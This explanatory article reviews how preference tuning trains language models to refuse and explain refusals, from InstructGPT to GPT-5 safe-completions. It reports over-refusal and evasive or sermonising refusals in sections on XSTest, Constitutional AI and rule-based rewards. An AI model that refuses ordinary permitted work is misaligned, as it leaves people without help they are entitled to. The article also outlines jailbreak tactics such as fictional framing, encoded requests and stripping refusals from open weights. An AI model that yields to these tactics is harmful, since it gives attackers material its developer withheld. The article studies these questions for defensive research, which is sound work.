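# Explained refusals, steering and sampling controls as defences against manipulation of RLHF-trained language models

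## How preference tuning works and what counts as manipulation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly from the internet, and then tune it to act as an assistant. The best-known tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Developers used some form of RLHF to tune ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

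Developers also use this kind of tuning to teach models to decline harmful requests, and often to explain why. Users can still persuade many models to comply, but adding steering and sampling controls to the tuning might make that harder. Steering sets a model's behaviour through an instruction, a special label or a change to its internal workings. Sampling controls change how the software picks each token from the model's predictions.

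### From demonstrations to a reward

Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, across the whole range of tasks customers requested, and called the result InstructGPT. GPT-3 alone was an unreliable assistant because it was trained to continue text such as web pages, which is a different task from following requests. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

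The procedure has three steps, and about 40 contractors did the human work. In the first step, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers by adjusting its weights (its learned numerical parameters) to make them more probable. This supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts.

Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so the next step relied on comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

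From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The difference between two such numbers gives the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training minimises −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), averaged over the pairs. This raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, with the strongest push where the reward model had the order wrong. Adding the same number to every score would change no prediction, so the researchers fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own demonstrations an average score of 0. When they tested reward models on contractors whose rankings weren't used in training,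 the models predicted the preferred answer 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for contractors whose rankings were used. So the reward model captures some preferences that people share, but only roughly.

The last step is the reinforcement learning proper. The language model receives a prompt x and writes an answer y, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization shifts the weights towards answers that score better. This step needs no new human labels. What the algorithm maximises is the score minus a penalty:

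r(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here π_RL is the probability that the model under training gives the answer, π_SFT is the probability that the supervised model gave it at the start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. OpenAI used β = 0.02, so an answer that has become 100 times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.09 points. The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from a limited set of answers and can give high scores to bad text that is very different from them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes the objective in the same two parts, a proxy for human preferences and a term for distance from the starting point.

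RLHF worked well by the standard the researchers set. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. RLHF is now one part of a longer "post-training" process, but developers still use the same basic method of comparisons and rewards.

The reward model scores a refusal such as "I won't help with that" in the same way as any other answer. The language model learns to refuse only to the extent that people's rankings, or the earlier demonstrations, favoured refusing on similar prompts.

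### A model that followed harmful instructions too

While collecting training data for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed that order for the final evaluations, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The effect of the training order shows in their tests of toxic language. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when instructed to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Training had made the model more responsive to instructions, including harmful ones.

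The researchers wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation is that, in most cases, the models follow the user's instruction even where that could cause harm. This was partly a deliberate choice. Of harmful or dishonest requests they wrote that "we allow our model to generate these outputs", because harm depends on where the output is used. For example, toxic text is a problem in a customer-service chatbot but useful to someone building a toxicity filter. They added that the same techniques could train a model to refuse certain instructions, and that they planned to try this in later versions.

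An appendix on the contractors' instructions also describes two difficulties with refusals. The first is that applications differ in risk, so developers would probably want refusals to be "configurable at inference time", meaning adjustable when the model runs, without retraining. The second is that a model might generalise too far and refuse innocuous requests.

In their discussion of open questions, directly after the remarks on refusals, Ouyang and colleagues suggested adding steering and sampling controls: "A promising future path is combining RLHF with other methods of steerability". They gave two examples. One was control codes, which are labels in the input that a model has learned to treat as instructions about how to answer. The other was changing the sampling procedure so that a smaller model guides the larger one's output.

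The 2022 proposal concerns getting models to do what people want in general. The researchers did not present it as a defence against users who try to get round a refusal, and they reported no experiment on it. The changed sampling procedure they meant was guidance from a second model, rather than a change to a randomness setting. These passages also do not discuss whether a model should explain its refusals. The idea that explained refusals, steering and sampling controls could together resist manipulation extends the proposal, and the evidence for it has to come from later work.

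The preference data changed first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), published a month after the InstructGPT paper, used separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness set, researchers asked crowdworkers to attack the model, for instance by asking for help planning a bank robbery, so that the reward model would be trained on the ways people actually try to provoke harmful answers.

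### Refusal, over-refusal and jailbreak

A request for how to blow up a house and a request for how to blow up a balloon differ by one word, but a general-purpose assistant should decline the first and answer the second.

A refusal is an answer in which the model partly or wholly declines to do what the user asked. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) separate refusals where the model lacks the ability or information to help from refusals where it ought not to help. Only the second kind matters for manipulation. They also distinguish judging whether an answer is a refusal, which annotators can do by reading it, from judging whether a refusal should occur. The model has to predict whether it should refuse before it answers, based on the user's messages and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). It learns to do this implicitly during tuning,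 and it can err by refusing when it should help or helping when it should refuse.

Over-refusal is the error of declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests for it with 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, plus 200 unsafe prompts made from the safe ones by changing as few words as possible. In these tests, Meta's Llama 2 called the balloon question "not meaningful" and did not answer it when given its original system prompt, but answered readily without that prompt.

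The test includes unsafe prompts because a model that never refuses anything would score perfectly on the safe ones. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 refused all 200 unsafe prompts at least in part, but it also fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A small model from Mistral, with no system prompt, fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts and complied with 64% of the unsafe ones. These 2023 results are long out of date, but evaluations still need to report both error rates.

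Refusals can also be hard or explained. A hard refusal gives no reason or alternative, while an explained refusal says why the model declines and may offer something safe instead. In the same test, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were hard refusals consisting of one stock sentence of apology.

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone might present a harmful request as part of a story. Röttger and colleagues thought it could be worth refusing some harmless fictional requests to block this method, so a developer may deliberately accept some over-refusal.

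Attack success rate measures how often jailbreaks work, but it is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts attempts or requests. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, succeeds 90 times in all, and gets at least one success on 60 of the requests. The attack success rate is 9% by attempt and 60% by request. The 60% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs only one good answer.

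### Manipulation and the access it requires

Manipulation here means a user's deliberate attempt to obtain behaviour that the model refuses. A user who asked InstructGPT for something harmful and got it was not manipulating the model, because there was no refusal to overcome. Someone who rewords the balloon question after a silly refusal fits the definition but does no harm. Attack success rates exclude such cases because they are measured only on harmful requests.

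A manipulator's options depend on how much of the system they can reach. *AI Steerability 360* (2026), a software toolkit for steering language models, groups its methods by whether they act on the input, the model's structure (its weights and architecture), its internal state as it runs, or the output. A company that hosts its own model controls all four, while its users control fewer.

Anyone typing into a chat application can only send prompts, and for some models the same is now true of programmers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can fail with an error if it sets either of two sampling parameters or the related temperature, which evens out or sharpens the odds between possible next tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, says that parameter support varies by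 model, particularly among newer reasoning models.

Other users can set the sampling parameters too. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepted them in November 2026, so a customer can set them on one Anthropic model but not another. A refusal then has to hold at every setting the provider permits, including settings the provider's safety tests may not have covered.

Users who have the weights, whether published by the developer or leaked, can run the model on their own machines, delete the system prompt, sample however they like, edit the model's internal state and train it further. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that open release makes harmful uses hard to limit, whereas a provider that serves the model itself can monitor use, limit its rate and cut people off, though with less transparency and more concentrated power. Such account-level controls have since become more precise.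 In October 2026 Anthropic began letting platforms that resell its models identify the end customer behind each request, so that a ban can apply to that customer alone rather than the whole platform.

| Defence | User sends prompts only | User also sets sampling | User holds the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | Can work | Can work, if they hold at every permitted setting | Can work until the user retrains or edits the model |
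| Developer's instructions or control codes | Can work | Can work | User can remove or replace them |
| Steering of internal activations | Can work | Can work | User can switch it off |
| Sampling controls | Can work | Can work only if they override the user's settings | User can switch them off |
| Monitoring, rate limits and bans | Can work | Can work | Do not apply |

"Can work" refers only to access. Whether a defence stops people who are trying to get past it has to be tested, and the results differ a good deal between defences. For published weights, trained refusals are the only defence listed that does not depend on the user choosing to keep it running, and they still stop people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

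## Training a model to decline and explain why

### How early assistants learned to be evasive

A reward model reproduces the preferences in its training data, including ones the developer didn't intend. Anthropic had this problem with the helpful and harmless assistant it described in April 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers when comparing responses to harmful requests.

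The crowdworkers were following instructions when they favoured replies with no content, because Anthropic had asked them to judge only harmlessness and such replies do no harm. The researchers thought the task's design might also have contributed. At each step of a conversation, workers had picked the more harmful of two answers, so they were marking bad answers rather than looking for good ones.

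An invented figure shows how such a preference enters the reward. Suppose crowdworkers often compare an evasive reply with a thoughtful refusal, and choose the evasive one 70% of the time. A reward model that fits these comparisons has to score the evasive reply higher, and the preference formula fixes the gap:

σ(r_evasive − r_thoughtful) = 0.7, so r_evasive − r_thoughtful = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

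Reinforcement learning then magnifies the gap. Perfectly maximising the RLHF objective would multiply the starting odds between two answers by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the multiplier is about e^42, which is more than a billion billion. Real training stops far short of that but shifts the odds in the same direction, so a 70% preference among workers can become a reply that the model gives almost every time.

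### Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that would still decline unethical requests but would always engage with the user and explain why. They had a language model judge harm, guided by a short list of written principles that they called a constitution. They could instead have collected new comparisons from crowdworkers told to prefer refusals that give reasons.

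The researchers began with a model they had tuned only for helpfulness, so it answered harmful requests too. When a user asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended a made-up app. The researchers then told the model to identify what was harmful about its answer, and it wrote that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Next they told it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advised strongly against the idea, called it an invasion of the neighbour's privacy and warned of legal trouble.

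For training, the researchers discarded the first answer and the critique, and kept the user's request paired with the rewritten answer. A model fine-tuned on many such pairs learns to give the explained refusal immediately. The refusal includes an explanation because the critique identified an objection and the rewritten answer included it.

The researchers started with 182,831 harmful prompts and ran four rounds of critique and revision for each. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless prompts.

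Large models produced revisions that were almost as harmless when the researchers asked for a rewrite directly, without a critique first. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally better than the originals. A model trained this way can therefore decline the right requests while giving reasons that are partly wrong.

The reinforcement learning stage follows ordinary RLHF, except that a separate feedback model, rather than people, compares answers for harmfulness. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. The feedback model is given both, along with a principle such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and picks A or B. The researchers recorded the probability the feedback model gave each letter, not just its pick, so the labels reflected how close each choice was.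 They trained a reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

In one variant, the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. It then gave each answer it chose a probability near 100%, and training on these labels led to more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the recorded probabilities to between 40% and 60%. By the formula above, the largest score gap a single label can imply is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

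In tests, crowdworkers chose between two models' answers at each turn of a conversation. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players and are meaningful only relative to one another. Among models with 52 billion parameters, those trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained with human feedback. The researchers also described the models trained with AI feedback as "virtually never evasive".

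The comparison favoured the new models to some extent, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The older assistant had learned from comparisons that favoured evasion, so behaviour that earlier workers had rewarded now lowered its harmlessness score. Its score even fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. A higher harmlessness score in these tests therefore reflects a mixture of less harm and less evasion.

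A related objection, from a commenter on an online forum, is that the paper's abstract describes a "harmless but nonevasive" assistant, although the experiments showed only that it was less harmful and less evasive than its predecessors. The objection is right about the wording, since differences in Elo scores can't show that a model meets any absolute standard.

Rewarding engagement also created a new problem. Models trained for too long became harsh towards users, or added the same boilerplate to most replies, such as telling people who asked offensive questions that they were valued and cared for. This usually happens when a model is optimised too hard for an imperfect reward. Certain kinds of sermon and reassurance scored well for these models, as saying nothing had for earlier ones. Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

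### Scoring the parts of a refusal

A principle to choose the less harmful answer doesn't define harm or specify how a refusal should sound, so both are left to the feedback model. Human annotators face the same difficulty when their instructions are vague. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

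OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from a detailed policy that assigns each kind of request one of three ideal responses. The model should comply with harmless requests, including those that only resemble harmful ones. For criminal advice and hate speech, it should give a hard refusal with a short apology. For self-harm, it should decline more gently and acknowledge the user's emotional state.

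The researchers then broke each ideal response into simple true-or-false statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, says the model can't comply, or criticises the user's request or values. A grader language model reads each answer and estimates the probability that each statement is true. Language models do this more reliably than they score an answer against a whole policy, but the grader has to be large. The largest one judged the statements correctly about 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

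These probabilities become part of the reward:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, usually the probability that one statement is true, and each w is a weight that sets how much that statement adds or subtracts.

Suppose an apology is worth 0.5, a clear refusal 1, judgemental language −1 and compliance with a forbidden request −3 (all figures here are invented). A polite refusal has probabilities of 0.95 for apologising, 0.98 for refusing and 0.05 for being judgemental, so the rules add about 1.4 to its score. A lecturing refusal has probabilities of 0.1, 0.98 and 0.9 for the same three features, so the rules add about 0.1. An answer that complies might get 2 points from the helpfulness model, but the rules subtract almost 3, which leaves it at about −1.

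The researchers didn't have to guess the weights. For each prompt they generated four answers of known quality. Where a hard refusal was the ideal, the set might contain one perfect refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. They then adjusted the weights to minimise this loss:

max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better)

The loss reaches zero once the better answer scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. Each type of response needs about 20 weights, so the fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. The main human labelling was a check of 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions. If the policy changes, a developer can rewrite the rules instead of collecting new comparisons.

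To test the method, members of the research team judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages.

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (helpfulness data only) | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

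Rule-based rewards scored higher on F1, which treats forbidden content and needless refusals as equally bad. A developer who worries more about misuse might prefer training on human comparisons. In an automated check on 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, the model trained on human comparisons produced forbidden content in about 0.2% of answers, against 4% with rule-based rewards and 31% with no safety training. However, the model trained with rule-based rewards made far fewer needless refusals than the one trained on human comparisons.

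An earlier model trained with the human comparisons refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues found that annotators had seldom included a refusal among the poor answers to harmless prompts, so the reward model was trained on about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. It learned to score refusals highly everywhere, even though the safety comparisons were only 1% of its training data. The researchers added a stock refusal to the poor answers for each harmless prompt and used the corrected data for the model in the table. At Anthropic the workers' preferences had caused the problem, whereas here the cause was the mix of examples, and the workers may have judged every answer correctly.

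The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards* reported that OpenAI said it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4. A developer could use this method to train explained refusals by writing a rule that rewards giving a reason. OpenAI's experiment, however, treated extra words as a fault in refusals involving criminal advice and hate speech.

### Reasoning over a written policy

Rule-based rewards build the policy into the scoring, but the model is never shown the policy during training and has to learn it from which answers score well. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the model the text of the policy. The method applies to reasoning models, which write a private chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI used it for o1, its first reasoning model.

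Training starts with a reasoning model tuned for helpfulness, without safety data. For each safety-related prompt, the researchers put the relevant part of OpenAI's policy in the system prompt and have a model reason through and answer the prompt. A second model, also given the policy, filters out poor examples. The researchers then delete the policy from the remaining examples, but keep the reasoning and answers, and fine-tune the model on them. Because the reasoning refers to rules that are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn the rules to reproduce it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the policy. Nobody has to write or label answers by hand.

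Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as Constitutional AI plus chain of thought. According to OpenAI, Constitutional AI uses its principles only to produce training labels, whereas deliberative alignment teaches the model the wording of its principles and how to apply them. The model can then apply them when it answers each new request.

OpenAI gives the example of a user who used a simple code to disguise a request for advice on evading the police. o1's private reasoning decoded the message, identified the trick, referred to the policy on assisting wrongdoing and concluded that the model should decline. The user saw only a one-sentence apology and refusal. So a model can generate detailed reasoning for a refusal without showing it to the user, and a developer who wants explained refusals has to ask for them separately.

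OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. Researchers elsewhere applied the same idea with *STAR-1*, a set of about 1,000 examples of reasoning based on safety policies. Fine-tuning on it improved the safety of reasoning models by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced their reasoning ability by about 1%.

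The blogger Zvi, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thought the method would work well for everyday refusals, since most existing jailbreaks look suspicious to a model that stops to consider what the user is really asking. But OpenAI tested the method against jailbreaks designed for models that didn't reason about policy, so Zvi expected new ones aimed at the reasoning itself. Zvi's broader worry was that the method makes a model better at following written rules but does nothing about rules that are wrong or a model with bad aims.

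### Rewarding the safest useful answer

Although o1 and its successor o3 could reason over a policy, they still had to choose between complying and refusing, and a request's wording could decide which they did. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering question but gave a hard refusal to the other, which sounded slightly more suspicious. Anyone who was refused could have obtained the details simply by asking in blander terms.

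The researchers' solution, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, was to judge the answer instead of the request. They call the approach safe-completion training. It builds on deliberative alignment and begins in the same way, with examples of a model reasoning over a policy that the researchers later remove. The examples now teach three kinds of response:

- A direct answer, when the request is harmless.
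- A safe-completion, when the topic is restricted but not forbidden. The model gives general guidance and leaves out the details that someone could act on.
- A refusal with redirection, when the model can't safely help even in part. It declines politely, gives a brief reason and suggests something else.

In one training example, a user asks whether it's possible to pay for gum and walk out with a pair of earbuds. In its reasoning, the model identifies this as a request for help with theft. It then declines, explains that taking the earbuds is illegal and can have serious consequences, and suggests saving up for a pair.

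In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score s between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance with the policy, 0 means a severe or definite violation, and values in between are for borderline or minor ones. The other gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by serving the user's wider interests with good alternatives and a clear, well-reasoned refusal. The reward is the product of the two:

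r = h · s

Invented scores for four answers to one harmful request show the effect.

| Answer | s | h | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Hard refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Explained refusal with a safe alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Partly unsafe answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Because OpenAI multiplies the scores, helpfulness cannot make up for a definite violation. If OpenAI had added them, full compliance would have earned 1.0 and the hard refusal 1.1, a difference small enough for scoring errors to reverse. Under multiplication, a hard refusal earns more than compliance, but an explained refusal earns six times as much as a hard refusal, so training moves the model towards giving reasons and alternatives.

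The method is weakest on borderline answers. With these numbers, if the partly unsafe answer's safety score rose above 0.67, it would score higher overall than the explained refusal. A reward model that is slightly too lenient about minor violations would therefore train the model to give partly unsafe answers instead of explained refusals.

This scheme rewards a refusal for being useful to the person asking, but not for resisting manipulation. The reward models also don't receive the private reasoning, so they can't check whether the reason a model gives is the one it acted on.

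OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. The old policy called for refusal whenever a request came too close to asking for advice on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but may not give instructions. If a user's harmful intent is obvious, for example because they announce a plan to hurt someone, the model should still decline to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

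GPT-5 handled the blandly worded pyrotechnics request differently from o3. It declined to give the specifics and said they could enable harmful or unsafe use, then pointed to professional standards and manufacturers' data and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

### GPT-5 against o3

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, two thirds of them about illicit activity. They compared two pairs of models. In the controlled pair, both models resembled OpenAI's o4-mini and differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe-completions. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two also differed in architecture, data and general ability, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the effect of the training method.

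Each model answered every prompt four times. Another model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified the intent of each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use. In dual-use prompts, the user's aim was unclear and the information could serve either purpose.

In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and barely changed safety on benign and malicious prompts. GPT-5 was safer than o3 for all three kinds of intent, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Since the controlled pair didn't show a similar gain on malicious prompts, much of GPT-5's gain on them probably came from its other advantages over o3.

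In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one on malicious prompts about illicit activity. The researchers thought the extra failures were probably less severe. Still, hard refusals work best on openly malicious requests because they give away no harmful information, whereas a model that tries to say something useful has more chances to reveal too much.

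Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than 1 point on the 4-point scale. The scale gives 1 point to a hard refusal, 2 to an answer that educates the user about safety and 3 to one with helpful alternatives, so a model that switches from hard refusals to explained ones scores higher almost by definition. The result confirms that the training changed the refusals as intended, but does not show how much users valued the change.

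The human ratings are better evidence on that question. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers as safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 in 32%. The share of answers they called clearly unsafe fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5.

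The unsafe answers also became less serious. The researchers had a model rate how much harm each unsafe answer to 620 prompts related to biological risks could do. It rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderate or high in severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts, so moderate or high-severity answers fell by an even larger proportion when measured as a share of all answers. The two models in the controlled pair were about equally safe on the biology prompts, but the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful.

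All of these prompts came from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Some users had bad intentions and some had probably disguised them, but nobody was tailoring an attack to the way these particular models had learned to answer. The experiments therefore don't measure how well safe-completions hold up against a tailored attack, such as asking for general guidance many times from different angles and combining the answers.

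OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a separate test that added known jailbreaks to harmful requests, and the differences between models were small. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers to 99.5% of the prompts about non-violent crime, against 98.5% for o3. The faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 93.4%, and its predecessor GPT-4o scored 93.7%. Both versions of GPT-5 had safe-completion training, so the training did little on its own to help the faster model against known attacks. The faster model improved significantly on illicit requests in difficult conversations without added jailbreaks, and OpenAI credited safe-completions for that gain. In the same test, it got worse on threatening hate speech and one category of sexual content.

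### How developers train and test refusals in 2026

OpenAI still used the approach a year later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the model's main safety results under the heading "Safe Completions". The headline figure is the share of responses and actions that the safety policies don't forbid, so hard refusals and explained ones both pass. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgemental caveats.

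Google DeepMind's 2026 model card *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the model is similar to its predecessor in safety and tone, and describes unjustified refusals as low. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports slightly better safety and tone than Gemini 3.0 Pro, again with few unjustified refusals. Both sets of results come from automated, non-adversarial tests.

Anthropic's recent results show that models that rarely refuse harmless requests don't always refuse harmful ones reliably. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to a high share of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 also rarely refused harmless requests, but handled single harmful requests badly somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Both models handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions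 in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat application, so training alone had left room for improvement.

Opus 5 also gave longer and more detailed answers than Anthropic wanted in some conversations about harm reduction, where a model gives safety information to people who may take a risk anyway. This fault fits the concern about models saying too much.

Anthropic also uses an alternative to hard refusals for Claude Fable 5. When a separate safety filter is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic calling this a far better experience than an outright refusal.

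OpenAI has made two further changes to how it trains refusals. In one, it has trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary, which covers more dual-use topics, to users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This is a version of an idea from Ouyang and colleagues, who suggested in 2022 that developers would want refusals they could adjust without retraining.

The other change is new training aimed at jailbreaks, including attacks written by other AI models. OpenAI reported that, on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the improvement to the new training techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol already belongs to the line of models that began with GPT-5 and safe-completions, so training on attacks probably explains more of the gain than any change in how the model words its refusals.

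## What the explanation adds and what it reveals to attackers

OpenAI's move to safe-completions changed much more than whether refusals gave reasons. If a model trained this way refuses fewer harmless requests or resists more jailbreaks, the explanations may have contributed little. To isolate their effect, an experiment would need to keep the requests fixed and change only how the refusals in the training data are worded.

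### Training on the reason without the refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided a typical training refusal into a statement, such as "I'm unable to assist with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. In the public dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 responses give a statement and then a rationale.

They took 256 safety examples from this dataset and had a language model rewrite the refusals in several versions, changing as little else as possible. One version kept only the statement, another only the rationale, and a third kept both. They mixed each version with the same 1,024 ordinary instructions and answers, then fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Base models have had no instruction tuning, so most of what these four learned about refusing came from the safety examples.

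A model trained on rationales alone can refuse without saying so. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, was asked how to blow up a house, it replied that this is highly illegal and dangerous and suggested professional help for any problems with the home, but it never said that it wouldn't answer. When asked how to blow up a balloon, it gave instructions. The same model trained on both refusal statements and rationales apologised and declined both requests.

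The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmless look-alikes are the safe prompts from XSTest, the test that includes the balloon question. The harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct, and the last column averages four benchmarks that include adversarially worded requests.

| Refusals in the training data | Harmless look-alikes answered | Harmful requests answered | Jailbreak-style prompts answered |
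| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement only | 48% | 2% | 25% |
| Statement and rationale | 39% | 2% | 21% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 6% | 20% |
| Rationale that names the request | 80% | 5% | Not reported |

Removing the stock statement reduced over-refusal here, but adding a rationale to it did not. Even moving the statement from the start of the refusal to the end raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60%. Rationales that named the request, for example by saying that counterfeiting money is illegal, worked better than rationales about "this kind of behavior", which led to answers on 66% of the harmless prompts.

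On the jailbreak-style prompts, the benefit came from the rationale, not the statement. Mistral's model answered 27% of them after training on statements alone, but only 16% with both parts and 15% with rationales alone. Google's Gemma improved by 2 or 3 percentage points with a rationale, and Alibaba's Qwen didn't improve at all. So explanations in the training data can make a model somewhat harder to fool, but how much depends heavily on the model.

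Removing the statement raised compliance on MaliciousInstruct from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for Mistral. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, and with GPT-5.1 as the judge the gap shrank to 2 points for Llama and disappeared for Mistral. But when they repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples, the rationale-only model answered more of these harmful requests than the model trained on both parts did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset size. The difference was usually a few points, and the largest was 9, for Mistral with 512 examples.

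Training on larger datasets of bare refusals made over-refusal much worse. Explanations limited this effect, a benefit the table does not show. With 2,048 examples, the Llama trained on refusal statements alone answered only 16% of the harmless prompts. The one trained on both statements and rationales answered 35%, and the one trained on rationales alone answered 70%.

### How stock phrases lead to over-refusal

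Kim and Kim attribute the effect to a shortcut. Harmful requests often contain words such as "kill" or "shoot", and nearly all the refusals open the same way. A model can fit such data by linking these words to that opening, without learning what makes a request harmful. It may then refuse a photographer who asks where to shoot a good photo.

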